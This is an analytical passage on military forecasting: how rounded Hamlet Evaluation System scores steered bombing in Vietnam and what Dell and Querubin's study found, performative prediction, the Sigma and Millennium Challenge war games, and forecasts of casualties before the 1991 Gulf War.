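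### How 2.49 became a 2

The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels, such as enemy military activity, law enforcement, education and land tenure. For each submodel it calculated how likely the hamlet was to belong to each of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It began by giving every class a probability of 20%, then updated the probabilities after each answer with Bayes's rule:

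P(class | answer) = P(answer | class) × P(class) / P(answer)

For example, if regular enemy tax collection is three times as likely in a D hamlet as in a B hamlet, a report of regular collection triples the odds that the hamlet is a D rather than a B.

The rule requires the probability of each answer in each class of hamlet, which nobody had measured. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, describe how the designers got these numbers for one submodel. The designers sent officers a survey that began "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely, so they threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. The resulting scores had several decimal places but depended on these averaged opinions. The method also treated each answer as independent evidence. If the enemy usually taxes and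 spreads propaganda in the same places, updating on both reports counts much of the same evidence twice.

The computer next gave each class points, from 5 for A down to 1 for E. It then calculated the expected number of points and rounded it to the nearest whole number.

| Class | Points | Probability, hamlet 1 | Probability, hamlet 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| B | 4 | 11% | 12% |
| C | 3 | 30% | 30% |
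| D | 2 | 36% | 35% |
| E | 1 | 18% | 18% |
| Expected points | | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Rounded score | | 2 (D) | 3 (C) |

The hamlets differ by one percentage point, which moves from D to B, yet one is rated insecure and the other middling. A third hamlet with 3.49 points would also get a 3, although it is almost a full grade safer than the one with 2.51.

The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall rating. For a pair of scores, it took the average and rounded down. Suppose both hamlets score 3 on a second submodel. Hamlet 1's scores of 2 and 3 average 2.5, which becomes 2, while hamlet 2's two 3s stay at 3. If both hamlets had scored 4 on the second submodel, both pairs would have come out as 3. A gap of 0.02 on one submodel could therefore change the overall rating or have no effect, depending on the other scores. Education and health care could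 also help change the rating, although those questions carried relatively little weight.

Air planners received only the overall rating for each hamlet and never saw the decimals. Dell and Querubin explain in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, that computing limits kept the mainframe from saving or printing them.

### From rating to air strike

More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to real-time intelligence. Corps commanders planned most of these in advance to fill a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions to assign an aircraft, but the military cut this procedure back as the air war grew. Declassified air force histories list hamlet security as one factor in the weekly plans, along with regional goals, enemy movements, and the position and safety of friendly troops.

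Comparing bombed hamlets with unbombed ones can't show what the bombing did, because planners targeted places where the Viet Cong were already strong. Dell and Querubin used the rounding to avoid this problem. They found the officers' averaged probabilities in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair in Washington. The advisers' answers were on computer tapes that probably survived only because of a subpoena in a lawsuit involving IBM. With the probabilities and the answers, Dell and Querubin could recalculate the decimals lost in rounding and measure how close each hamlet had come to a different overall rating.

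Hamlets just below and just above a threshold had been very similar before the rating, including in how often the Americans had bombed them. Advisers did not know the probabilities, so they could hardly have manipulated which side of the threshold a hamlet fell on. Its placement was therefore close to random.

In a sample of about 12,000 hamlets, scoring just below a threshold raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, compared with an average of 28%. The advisers' reports did not distinguish bombs from shells, but Dell and Querubin found no immediate change in ground operations, so they attribute the increase mainly to aircraft.

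The 1969 pilot provides a placebo test because the computer calculated ratings that year but planners did not receive them. If hamlets just below the thresholds had some hidden feature that attracted bombs, they should have been bombed more in 1969 too. The estimated difference was −1.6 points, and its margin of error rules out an increase as large as 5.4 points.

Comparing the individual thresholds provides another check. A hamlet that just missed an A had about a 10% chance of a strike in a given month, compared with 5% for one that just earned it. Hamlets just above and just below the C–D threshold both had about a 50% chance. Security later worsened just below the thresholds where the lower rating had brought more strikes, but not just below the C–D threshold. We would expect this pattern if the strikes made security worse, although the sample near the lower thresholds was small.

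### What the bombing did

Dell and Querubin report each effect as the change from no strikes to strikes in 26% of the months between the rating and the American withdrawal, which was the average. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
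| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Participation in civic organisations | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

In every estimate, bombing strengthened the Viet Cong and weakened the government it was supposed to protect. The size of each effect is much less certain than its direction, and the increase in attacks could be due to chance.

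The effects also depend on an extrapolation. Over the whole period, landing just below a threshold increased bombing by only 4.4 percentage points, and the published estimates imply that it raised the chance of a guerrilla squad by about 4.5 points. Dividing 4.5 by 4.4 gives an effect of about 1.03 per unit of bombing, and multiplying that by the average of 0.26 gives 27 points. This assumes that each extra month of strikes does as much harm as the last, which can't be true at every level of bombing, because strikes in every month would then raise the chance of a squad by 103 points. The evidence is stronger for the effect of a modest increase in bombing than for the full 27 points.

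One explanation is that the bombs often hit the wrong people. Many guerrillas were part-time fighters who lived at home and looked like anyone else. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target. In RAND interviews with prisoners and defectors, Viet Cong volunteers were more likely than draftees to have grievances against the government, such as the killing of a relative.

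Dell and Querubin present evidence against two other explanations. Village squads consisted of local people and nearby areas did not become safer, which suggests that bombing did not just move existing guerrillas between villages. Advisers also do not seem to have exaggerated the threat to justify the strikes. South Vietnamese officials continued the reports for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect on security did not change detectably. Opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers also found more fear of Viet Cong terrorism just below the thresholds.

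The results apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower rating. When planners had detailed intelligence on an important target, they would have bombed it whatever its rating, and the study can't show whether those strikes worked. Evidence from other wars is mixed. Dell and Querubin cite a 2009 study by Jason Lyall, which found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in shelled villages in Chechnya.

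A second comparison in the study fits the bombing results but is less conclusive. The Marines, who commanded the northernmost region, put small units in villages and supported schools and clinics, while the army, in the adjacent region, relied more on firepower. Among 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, those on the Marines' side had fewer Viet Cong attacks and were less likely to have armed Viet Cong present. The Viet Cong's political organisation was about equally active on both sides. Other differences between the two services could explain part of the gap.

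### The feedback loop

A low rating led to more bombing in the next quarter. The bombing made the hamlet less secure, so the advisers' answers at the end of that quarter produced a lower score, which led to still more bombing. Hamlets whose scores had once fallen just below a rounding threshold suffered more strikes, on average, than similar hamlets just above it until the Americans withdrew. Without such a loop, the difference should have faded quickly, because two nearly identical hamlets would soon have received the same ratings again. Planners returning to familiar targets could explain some of this, but the later fall in security is good evidence for the loop.

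Bombing may also have lowered the score directly. NARA's copy of the questionnaire includes questions on whether friendly forces had killed residents or damaged their property, and one submodel rated the impact of military activity. If these answers counted toward the score, a strike could make a hamlet look less secure even if it created no new guerrillas.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name performative prediction to forecasts that change what they predict. They define a model's performative risk as

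R(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, z for a case and ℓ for the model's error on that case, such as the squared gap in a Brier score. E is the average over cases. Ordinary machine learning assumes the cases come from a fixed population, D, but in performative prediction the population depends on the model in use, so it is written D(θ).

Retraining may not fix the problem. A developer can retrain a model on the data its own predictions have produced until the model stops changing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It predicts the outcomes it has helped to cause as well as any model of its kind could, but those outcomes may be worse than the ones a different model would have produced. Training minimizes only prediction error, so a burned village does not count against a model that predicted the outcome.

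A score can therefore look accurate while the policy it guides does harm. Suppose 40% of a group of similar hamlets will have a guerrilla squad if the Americans leave them alone, and 67% will if the Americans bomb them. Suppose also that planners bomb any hamlet whose forecast chance of having a squad is 50% or more.

| Forecast of a squad | Planners' decision | Hamlets with a squad | Brier score |
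|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | Bomb | 67% | 0.22 |
| 40% | Leave alone | 40% | 0.24 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because each leads to the decision that makes it correct. The forecast of 67% gets the better Brier score, since outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%. A developer who compared the two models on accuracy would therefore choose the one whose forecasts lead to more guerrillas. If a general checked the results, he would find that the hamlets with high forecasts really were dangerous.

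To discover the harm, the general would need to compare the bombed hamlets with similar ones that nobody had bombed. The rounding deprived planners of information they could have used, but it accidentally created that comparison, and half a century later Dell and Querubin used it to measure the harm that planners could not.

### Tracking control and choosing targets

Other analysts found the HES useful, including some who distrusted official reports. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered an independent study of who controlled the countryside. The Vietnam Special Studies Group carried it out, and James Bullington, a diplomat who served on the group, describes the work in Small Wars Journal. The group checked HES data against other reports and visited 12 key provinces. It counted a hamlet as under government control only if its security forces were adequate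 and a working administration stayed there day and night. It treated a hamlet as contested if neither side could shut the other out.

| Date | Rural population under government control | Rural population under Viet Cong control |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1967 | 20% | 49% |
| After the Tet Offensive, early 1968 | 14% | 55% |
| December 1969 | 62% | 8% |

Some of this measure's results were unwelcome to officials. It put only a fifth of the rural population under government control at the end of 1967, and it showed the government losing ground during Tet. In 1970 the group also warned that the enemy was not near defeat and that the gains depended on American help. It found that popular support mostly followed military control, so that support could reverse if the enemy recovered. Bullington argues that the campaign against the guerrillas succeeded, and that South Vietnam fell in 1975 to North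 Vietnam's regular army. He took part in that campaign and has a stake in the verdict, but the group's warnings held up well.

Control in this sense was narrow, because a family that fled a bombed hamlet for a government-held town would count as a gain in control, whatever it thought of the government. *CORDS and the Village System*, a history of the pacification programme, attributes part of the Communists' loss of population in the Mekong Delta to people moving because of allied firepower. Dell and Querubin found no clear effect of bombing on hamlet population for 1970 to 1972, so flight was probably a smaller factor by then.

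The group's approval of the data is consistent with Dell and Querubin's findings, because the data could describe a hamlet reasonably well and still be a poor basis for bombing it. The group studied 1967 to 1969, before air planners received the revised ratings, and asked who controlled each hamlet, not what a strike would do there. Dell and Querubin also rely on the advisers' answers for much of their evidence of harm.

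In 1968, Pool and colleagues judged the original system sound for following trends down to the district level, but doubted that specific indicators were reliable enough to assess a single hamlet. Yet their report also suggested that advisers could use the system to "identify priority areas for military operations". As with body counts, errors that cancelled out in a total could still distort the figure for a single place.

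If planners had seen two hamlets' unrounded scores, 2.49 and 2.51, instead of 2 and 3, they would probably have treated the hamlets alike. But they would still have sent more aircraft to less secure places, on the untested assumption that bombing would make those places safer. To choose targets well, they needed to forecast each hamlet's security in the next quarter both with a strike and without one. They also needed to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill, and the American military later set limits on that number.

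## War games whose warnings were set aside: Sigma in 1964 and Millennium Challenge in 2002

The planners who bombed poorly rated hamlets had no forecast of how the Viet Cong would respond. A war game can supply one, because somebody plays the enemy and can do more than absorb losses. Adjudication, the step between moves, determines what each move achieved. In 1964 the Pentagon used games to test the bombing of North Vietnam before the campaign began, and the simulated bombing failed. In 2002 it paid for a far larger game, in which a retired Marine general playing the enemy sank an American aircraft carrier and many of the ships around it. Neither result had much effect on what the government did next.

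### Bombing North Vietnam on paper

The Joint Staff ran the Sigma games in the Pentagon's basement from 1962 to 1967. Most Pentagon games were about military campaigns, but these also covered politics, economics and diplomacy (Schneider and Ganz, 2024, *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*). Each Sigma game took almost 1,000 hours to design and play. Players included national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, Air Force General Curtis LeMay and General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1964.

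There were two Sigma games in 1964. According to the archive's record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the first ran from 6 to 9 April, with three teams of about 15 people and two moves. It used free adjudication, in which umpires judge the results themselves instead of following fixed rules. *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* proposed holding the second in mid-September, and Bundy agreed to take part.

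The American team used nearly the same plan from one Sigma game to the next. It bombed North Vietnam to destroy important targets and lower morale, hoping the government in Hanoi would give way. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes a 1964 game in which Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam and responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. When play ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than ever.

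The war followed a similar course. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965, and Hanoi sent more men. The Hoover Institution, which keeps the game records, credits the games with predicting the dates on which the bombing would start and the Marines would land at Da Nang. The forecast of Hanoi's response is more impressive than the match on dates. Some of the players were helping to plan American policy, and a scenario based on current plans will resemble what the planners do later, but no American controlled how Hanoi responded.

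### What officials did with the result

Two players, McCone at the CIA and Ball at the State Department, recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked Rusk why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic".

LeMay, Bundy and McNamara criticized the games instead. According to Schneider and Ganz, the critics complained that the games did not give "sufficient weight to airpower", and McNamara thought the games put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage.

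The first complaint suited an air force general's interests, but it wasn't foolish, because umpires who doubt that bombing works will tend to rule that it hasn't worked. The game with Wheeler was part of a larger study led by Robert H. Johnson of the State Department, whose committee had doubted the case for bombing from the start. Wheeler's play is better evidence than the umpires' rulings, because he had no obvious reason to want the bombing to fail, yet he made clear that he would not give in if he were in Hanoi's place. He was still an American general guessing how North Vietnam's leaders thought. McNamara's complaint is harder to defend, because the attrition strategy later failed even though Hanoi's losses were enormous.

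It is unclear whether President Johnson ever heard about the games. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went any further than McNamara. Robert Johnson believed that the president had probably read his study's conclusions. Both could be right if the White House received the study's conclusions but not the game's results.

The president might have gone ahead anyway. Robert Johnson admitted that his committee could not suggest another strategy that would have prevented a Communist victory, and officials were unwilling to accept a negotiated settlement that would probably lead to one. "Policy makers felt that they had no alternative," he said. The game gave them a forecast of what would happen if they bombed, but they also had a bleak forecast for not bombing. An official who thinks every alternative is certain to fail may still choose a plan that will probably fail.

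### Nineteen ships in ten minutes

Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game to explore how American forces would fight in the following decade. According to Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, it cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at nine sites with live forces and 17 with simulations. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, spent two years preparing it.

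One of the new methods being tested, operational net assessment, was a kind of forecasting system. It combined intelligence on an enemy's forces, politics and economy in a matrix of causes and effects, so that a staff could anticipate the effects of its own actions. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the work on these concepts, had at first imagined a "smart box" that would take in a problem and produce courses of action.

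The scenario was set in 2007 in a country resembling Iran or Iraq, where a rogue commander had seized disputed islands. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the American side, Blue, with 350 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the enemy side, Red, with 90. Before the game began, General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, promised "free play" and said that Red could win.

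Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum whose final demand was surrender. Van Riper decided to strike first. Red sent its most sensitive orders by courier to avoid interception. It launched missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Blue's missile defences and sank 19 ships, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Van Riper recalled that the attack took "five, maybe ten minutes".

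According to *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), a report that stayed secret until 2024, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed these losses, rather than taking them straight from a computer. He later learned that a fault in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed every hit by those missiles, the fleet's losses fell by only one cruiser.

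The exercise's control group ruled instead that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the group worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.

Kernan pointed to two other faults at the September press briefing transcribed in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The real ships had to keep to approved training lanes near the coast, so the software moved the simulated fleet there too, although the navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated self-defence systems, which had been firing at civilian traffic.

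These faults make 19 a poor estimate of what a real fleet would lose, but they don't explain why Blue's staff failed to see the attack coming. An intelligence summary dated 15 July had noted that Red seemed to be training to hit a major American ship with missiles from several directions at almost the same time. Red rehearsed the attack on 26 July with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. Cash, who could see both sides' plans, said that Bell had sensed the danger but the staff had "absolutely no idea". He said the net assessment, which should have warned them, had "obviously" failed.

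### Refloating the fleet and scripting the rest

Kernan had the ships refloated, and the case for doing so was strong. Paratroopers and Marines were waiting to practise real landings, and their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Ending the game would have wasted most of the money and the troops' time. According to Slate, organisers script both sides of many war games, and few allow completely free play.

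The control group then went much further. Van Riper and Zenko describe these interventions among others:

| Red's plan or advantage | What control did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, if Blue invaded the mainland | Forbade them | Out of character for Red's commander; the live landings could not wait |
| Air defences near the landing routes | Made Red expose them to attack, then forbade it to fire on the transports | The live landings had to go ahead |
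| Troops on four disputed islands | Had those on two islands surrender | Blue could not assemble enough force to take all four |
| The Red commander's hidden location | Scripted his location each day, and then his death | Blue could not find him |

From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to him. That day, new rules for the night shift allowed Blue, but not Red, to start fights. Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. Blue went on to achieve most of its objectives.

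Kernan's main defence was that Van Riper had confused an experiment with an exercise. The organisers wanted to know, for example, whether Bell could plan a landing from an aircraft in flight, and whether a staff could organise a raid at short notice. Kernan said that winning or losing the raid mattered less than how the commander planned it. This is a good defence of tests of communications and planning, which can still be valid with a scripted enemy, but not of the larger claim that the new methods would defeat an enemy quickly, because that depends on what the enemy does.

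Kernan also insisted, "We did not preconceive anything." Joint Forces Command contradicted this in its 752-page official report, released about a decade later. According to the report, the controllers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", and the script "ensured a blue team operational victory". The report also credits Blue's win to its larger and better forces. Because of the script, it is impossible to tell whether Blue would have won a free contest after the refloating.

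The organisers did act on some of what they learned. Kernan said in September that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and he held back the net assessment. Bell called the defeat a disaster "from which we all learned a great lesson" and estimated that he later set up at least 20 red teams, which attack their own side's plans. But officials also told the press that the exercise had validated every major concept. If they meant that the concepts had beaten an enemy, they were presenting the control group's decisions as the outcome of a test, which came close to responsibility laundering.

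*How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, by Jones, reports that the official report called the loss of the fleet only "moderately unsuccessful". Jones sees the defeat as a forecast of the trouble that low-tech enemies would cause in Iraq after 2003. The connection is weak, since Iraq never sank an American fleet and the later insurgents fought on land. The exercise was a good warning that a staff with excellent technology could miss a simple attack, but it didn't predict the course of a particular war.

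### What one or two runs can show

Each play of a war game shows only one of the many ways a battle could go. If the players repeated Millennium Challenge, ships might arrive at different times or a Blue officer might notice the rehearsal. The table shows the chance that Red would win every run, given its true chance of winning each one and assuming the runs are independent.

| Red's true chance of winning a run | Wins 1 of 1 | Wins 2 of 2 | Wins 10 of 10 |
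|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | almost never |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | almost never |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 35% |

A common rule is to reject any estimate of Red's chance of winning that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. By that rule, one Red win excludes only chances below 5%. Two wins in a row exclude chances below 22%, and ten exclude chances below 74%. Ten runs of Millennium Challenge would have cost about $2.5 billion.

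Someone who was almost certain of the opposite can still learn a lot from a single run. Suppose an admiral thinks the fleet's chance of losing is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. A loss is 30 times as likely under the second view, so after one loss the admiral should be about 97% sure that the chance is 30%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the simulation is so faulty that it would sink the fleet whatever its real chance of losing. The probability of a loss is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208 under the first view and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 under the second, so the admiral should be only about 68% sure. Kernan's two faults therefore matter a lot to anyone who treats the result as a probability.

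The Sigma games gave similar results with different players and scenarios, so together they are stronger evidence than a single game. But they weren't independent, because the same institution staged them and Americans played the North Vietnamese. Shared mistakes about Hanoi would have appeared in every game, and playing more games, even thousands with AI systems as the players, would not have corrected them.

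Adjudicators can also overrule a result they find unbelievable or unwelcome. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) compares Millennium Challenge with a game that Japanese officers played before the 1942 Battle of Midway, where Japan lost four carriers. Several Japanese carriers sank in the game, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle.

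For these reasons, people who run war games generally use them to look for problems. Schneider and Ganz write that games don't always predict the future correctly but can expose risks and flaws in a plan. Cash described trying hard to make a new concept fail, recording why it failed, and seeing whether anyone could fix it. One run can be enough to find a problem. After Red surprised the fleet, Blue could ask why nobody had acted on the rehearsal, regardless of whether the attack would work one time in ten or nine.

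### Discarded forecasts and remembered warnings

A better forecast would not have helped much in either case. Officials who disliked the Sigma results could dismiss the method, and the controllers of Millennium Challenge could rewrite the result. They could have done the same to a perfectly calibrated probability from a staff or an AI model. Keeping the original forecast on record, where outsiders can compare it with what happened, would at least make the change visible. Van Riper tried to do this by giving six copies of his report to senior officers, but he received no response, and it took Jones 11 years to get a partly censored copy released.

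But these two cases are famous because the warnings look right in hindsight, so they can't show how often war games are right, and McNamara could not know in 1964 whether Sigma's warning was sound. Suppose the Pentagon plays 200 games, 100 of them end in a serious warning, and 10 of those warnings are sound. A historian could later write about the 10 sound warnings, but an official who had heeded all 100 would have dropped 90 plans needlessly.

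Successful warnings are also easy to overlook, because few people remember a game that persuaded a commander to cancel a bad plan. Famous warnings can be wrong too, as several well-known forecasts of American deaths were before the 1991 Gulf War, when they were far too high. Measuring how well officials use warnings would require a list of all the games, what each one predicted and what officials then did. The narrower lesson about rewriting results doesn't need such a list, because a scripted victory is poor evidence for a plan whether or not the original warning was right.

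## Casualty forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and within a week the United States was sending troops to Saudi Arabia. Over the next six months, army planners, think-tank analysts and professors forecast the American casualties (killed and wounded) in a war to drive the Iraqis out. The army forecast 20,000 casualties in the first five days of ground combat. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, attacked on the ground on 24 February and stopped about 100 hours later. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) gives the American losses as 148 killed in action and 467 wounded, with another 235 deaths from non-hostile causes.

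The 1991 Gulf War is the clearest public test of combat models against a real war, because several forecasters published dated casualty estimates and stated their assumptions. The Pentagon could also count American dead far more reliably than it had counted enemy dead in Vietnam.

### Lanchester's square law

One of the simplest combat models comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published it around the start of the First World War. Suppose that every soldier can shoot at every enemy soldier. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of soldiers on the two sides, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one soldier on each side hits the enemy. Then each side shrinks at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

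dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives aA dA = bB dB, and integrating shows that the quantity

aA² − bB²

stays the same throughout the battle. Numbers enter as a square because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more people. Effectiveness has only the first of these advantages, so it is not squared.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally effective ones until one side has nobody left. The constant is 1,000² − 800² = 360,000, so the larger side wins with √360,000 = 600 soldiers remaining. The table shows what happens if the soldiers on the smaller side are more effective.

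| Effectiveness of the smaller side's soldiers | Winner | Winner's survivors | Larger side's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Larger side | 600 | 400 |
| 1.4 times | Larger side | 322 | 678 |
| 1.5 times | Larger side | 200 | 800 |
| 1.6 times | Smaller side | 122 | 1,000 |

Raising one uncertain input by about 7%, from 1.5 to 1.6, changes the predicted winner. The forecast of losses goes wrong well before that point, since the larger side's losses double between the first row and the third while the winner stays the same. Most forecasters in 1990 made this kind of error, predicting the right winner but the wrong losses.

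Real battles don't follow Lanchester's square law closely. The Dupuy Institute reports that Lanchester's equations failed when analysts tested them against data from two large Second World War battles, the Ardennes and Kursk. It also quotes the analyst Brian McCue, who argues that the outcome the square law predicts is one of the least likely. For two equal forces, for example, the law predicts that both sides shrink to nothing together. But if chance decides who hits whom, the side that gets ahead early has more people shooting, so its lead tends to grow and it usually finishes with a good number of survivors.

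### Models fitted to history and to willpower

Trevor Dupuy, a retired army colonel, started from past battles instead. The Dupuy Institute reprints a description of the method by James Taylor of the Naval Postgraduate School. Dupuy's Quantified Judgment Model gives each weapon a lethality score, adjusts the scores for terrain and weather, and adds them up into a force strength. It limits how much some weapons can count, so that aircraft cannot fully replace ground troops. It then multiplies the strength by factors for circumstances such as posture and surprise, and by a factor for troop quality:

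combat power = force strength × circumstances × troop quality

Curves fitted to past battles convert the ratio of the attacker's combat power to the defender's into forecasts of losses, ground gained, and success or failure. Suppose an attacker has a strength of 100 and a defender 80, but prepared positions multiply the defender's power by 1.5, to 120. The attacker is then weaker, with a ratio of 0.83. If the attacker's troops are 1.5 times as good, the ratio rises to 1.25. As in Lanchester's law, an estimate of troop quality can decide the forecast, and before a war forecasters have to base that estimate on other wars.

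Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, used his adaptive dynamic model, in which commanders react to losses. Each side will tolerate a certain rate of loss. Above that rate, a defender falls back, which reduces losses, and an attacker eases the pressure. For example, a defender that will accept losing 3% of its force a day but loses 5% retreats faster the next day.

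Army staffs had a cruder tool, a field manual table that Anderson (2020) reproduces in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*. In the table, a division attacking a fortified zone loses 6.3% of its strength in battle on the first day and 3.2% on each later day. Over five days, a division of 17,000 would lose about 19%, or 3,250 soldiers, and six divisions would lose about 19,500. The army may have reached its figure of 20,000 in another way, but ordinary planning factors easily produce a number of that size. The table had entries for the type of unit and the type of operation but none for the enemy, so the forecast would have been the same for an attack on Iraqi conscripts as for one on an elite Soviet division.

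### The forecasts and the result

Most of the forecasts below come from The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016). Dupuy's own forecasts come from the institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016), and Epstein's exact figures come from The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991).

| Date | Forecaster | Assumptions | US killed and wounded | US killed |
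|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 (press report) | Joint Chiefs and National Security Council | Computer war games, probably of a frontal attack with one army corps and Marines | 20,000–30,000 | Not given |
| November 1990 | Barry Posen, political scientist | Frontal attack lasting about 20 days; loss rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the lower case |
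| December 1990 | Joshua Epstein | Ground attack lasting 15–21 days | 3,344–16,059 | 1,049–4,136 |
| December 1990 (reported briefing) | Medical staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war | Made after planners had chosen a flanking attack | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| January 1991 | Trevor Dupuy, "Bulldozer" | Bombing, then a frontal assault | 10,190–11,290 | 1,858–2,068 |
| January 1991 | Trevor Dupuy, "RazzleDazzle" | Bombing, then encirclement from three directions | 6,853–8,053 | 1,319–1,529 |
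| January 1991 | Trevor Dupuy, "Siege" | Longer bombing and border raids, then a ground attack | 2,422–6,809 | 564–1,339 |
| 15 January 1991 | John Mearsheimer, political scientist | Victory in a week or less; no model | Not given | Under 1,000 |
| Mid-February 1991 | Army Personnel Command | First five days of combat | 20,000 | Not given |
| **Result** | | 38 days of bombing, then four days of ground war | **615** | **148** |

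The September forecast is not really comparable with the result because it probably assumed a frontal attack, which never took place. The Center for Defense Information, a group critical of the Pentagon, expected 10,000 Americans to die in a drive to Baghdad, but that forecast is not really comparable either because the coalition stopped long before reaching the city. But the medical staff and the Personnel Command still expected 20,000 casualties after planners had adopted the flanking attack.

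Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, reportedly ran hundreds of computer war games between August and January. Anderson cites one with 10,000 killed and 35,000 wounded, and another with 30,000 casualties in the first 20 days.

### Who came close?

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, reports that the best published forecast was too high by a factor of three, the next best by a factor of six, and most by more than ten. Mearsheimer correctly predicted that fewer than 1,000 Americans would die, but 900 deaths would also have fit his prediction. He also predicted that American troops would reach Kuwait City a day or two after the ground war began, and they did. He based his forecast on the sound judgment that coalition troops were far better than Iraqi ones. But he expected armoured forces to keep losses low by breaking through the middle of the Iraqi defences, and he did not foresee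 the long air campaign.

Dupuy is harder to grade because he gave several forecasts. In December 1990 he told Congress that casualties would not exceed 2,000, with fewer than 500 killed. The book that followed in January gave the scenarios in the table and described them as probably accurate to within 50%. Even the lower limit for "Siege", 1,451, was more than twice the real total. Anderson, an army major, takes a different figure from the same book, 3,337 casualties, and argues that Dupuy did far better than the army. Dupuy did, since the army's forecast was several times higher. But Anderson also repeats Dupuy's postwar calculation that shortening the forecast to a five-day ground war gives 540 casualties, within about 4% of the Pentagon's figure of 519 for the ground campaign. The length of the war was one of the things a forecast had to predict, so this adjustment uses part of the outcome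 to correct the forecast. The Dupuy Institute nevertheless lists the Gulf War among the wars whose casualty rates it predicted correctly.

Dupuy deserves more credit for the plan than for the casualty estimates. The book recommended starting with an air campaign, adding raids and siege operations if Iraq did not surrender, and finishing with an encirclement. The coalition's campaign resembled this plan. The book also said that bombing in open desert might by itself destroy the Iraqi army's ability to fight. During the air campaign, before the ground attack, Dupuy said publicly that the casualty estimates were probably too high.

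At least one public casualty forecast was meant to influence how the war would be fought. Edward Luttwak, a defence analyst who wanted the military to rely on air power, had warned the Senate that a ground invasion would cause thousands of deaths. He said afterwards, "I was not going to give my real forecast of casualties," and told the Seattle Times that advocates make forecasts only when doing so helps their cause. Scoring forecasts with a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score encourages honesty only if forecasters care more about their score than about the decision they are trying to influence.

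### Why so few Americans died

In March 1991 Dupuy attributed the forecast's errors to underestimating the air campaign, underestimating how much better the coalition's troops were, and not expecting the Iraqis to be so surprised. The troop numbers were also wrong. He had assumed 480,000 Iraqi soldiers against 435,000 coalition troops, but a later US Air Force study estimated that desertion, leave, understrength units and bombing had left only 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqis to face the ground attack, against about 540,000 coalition troops.

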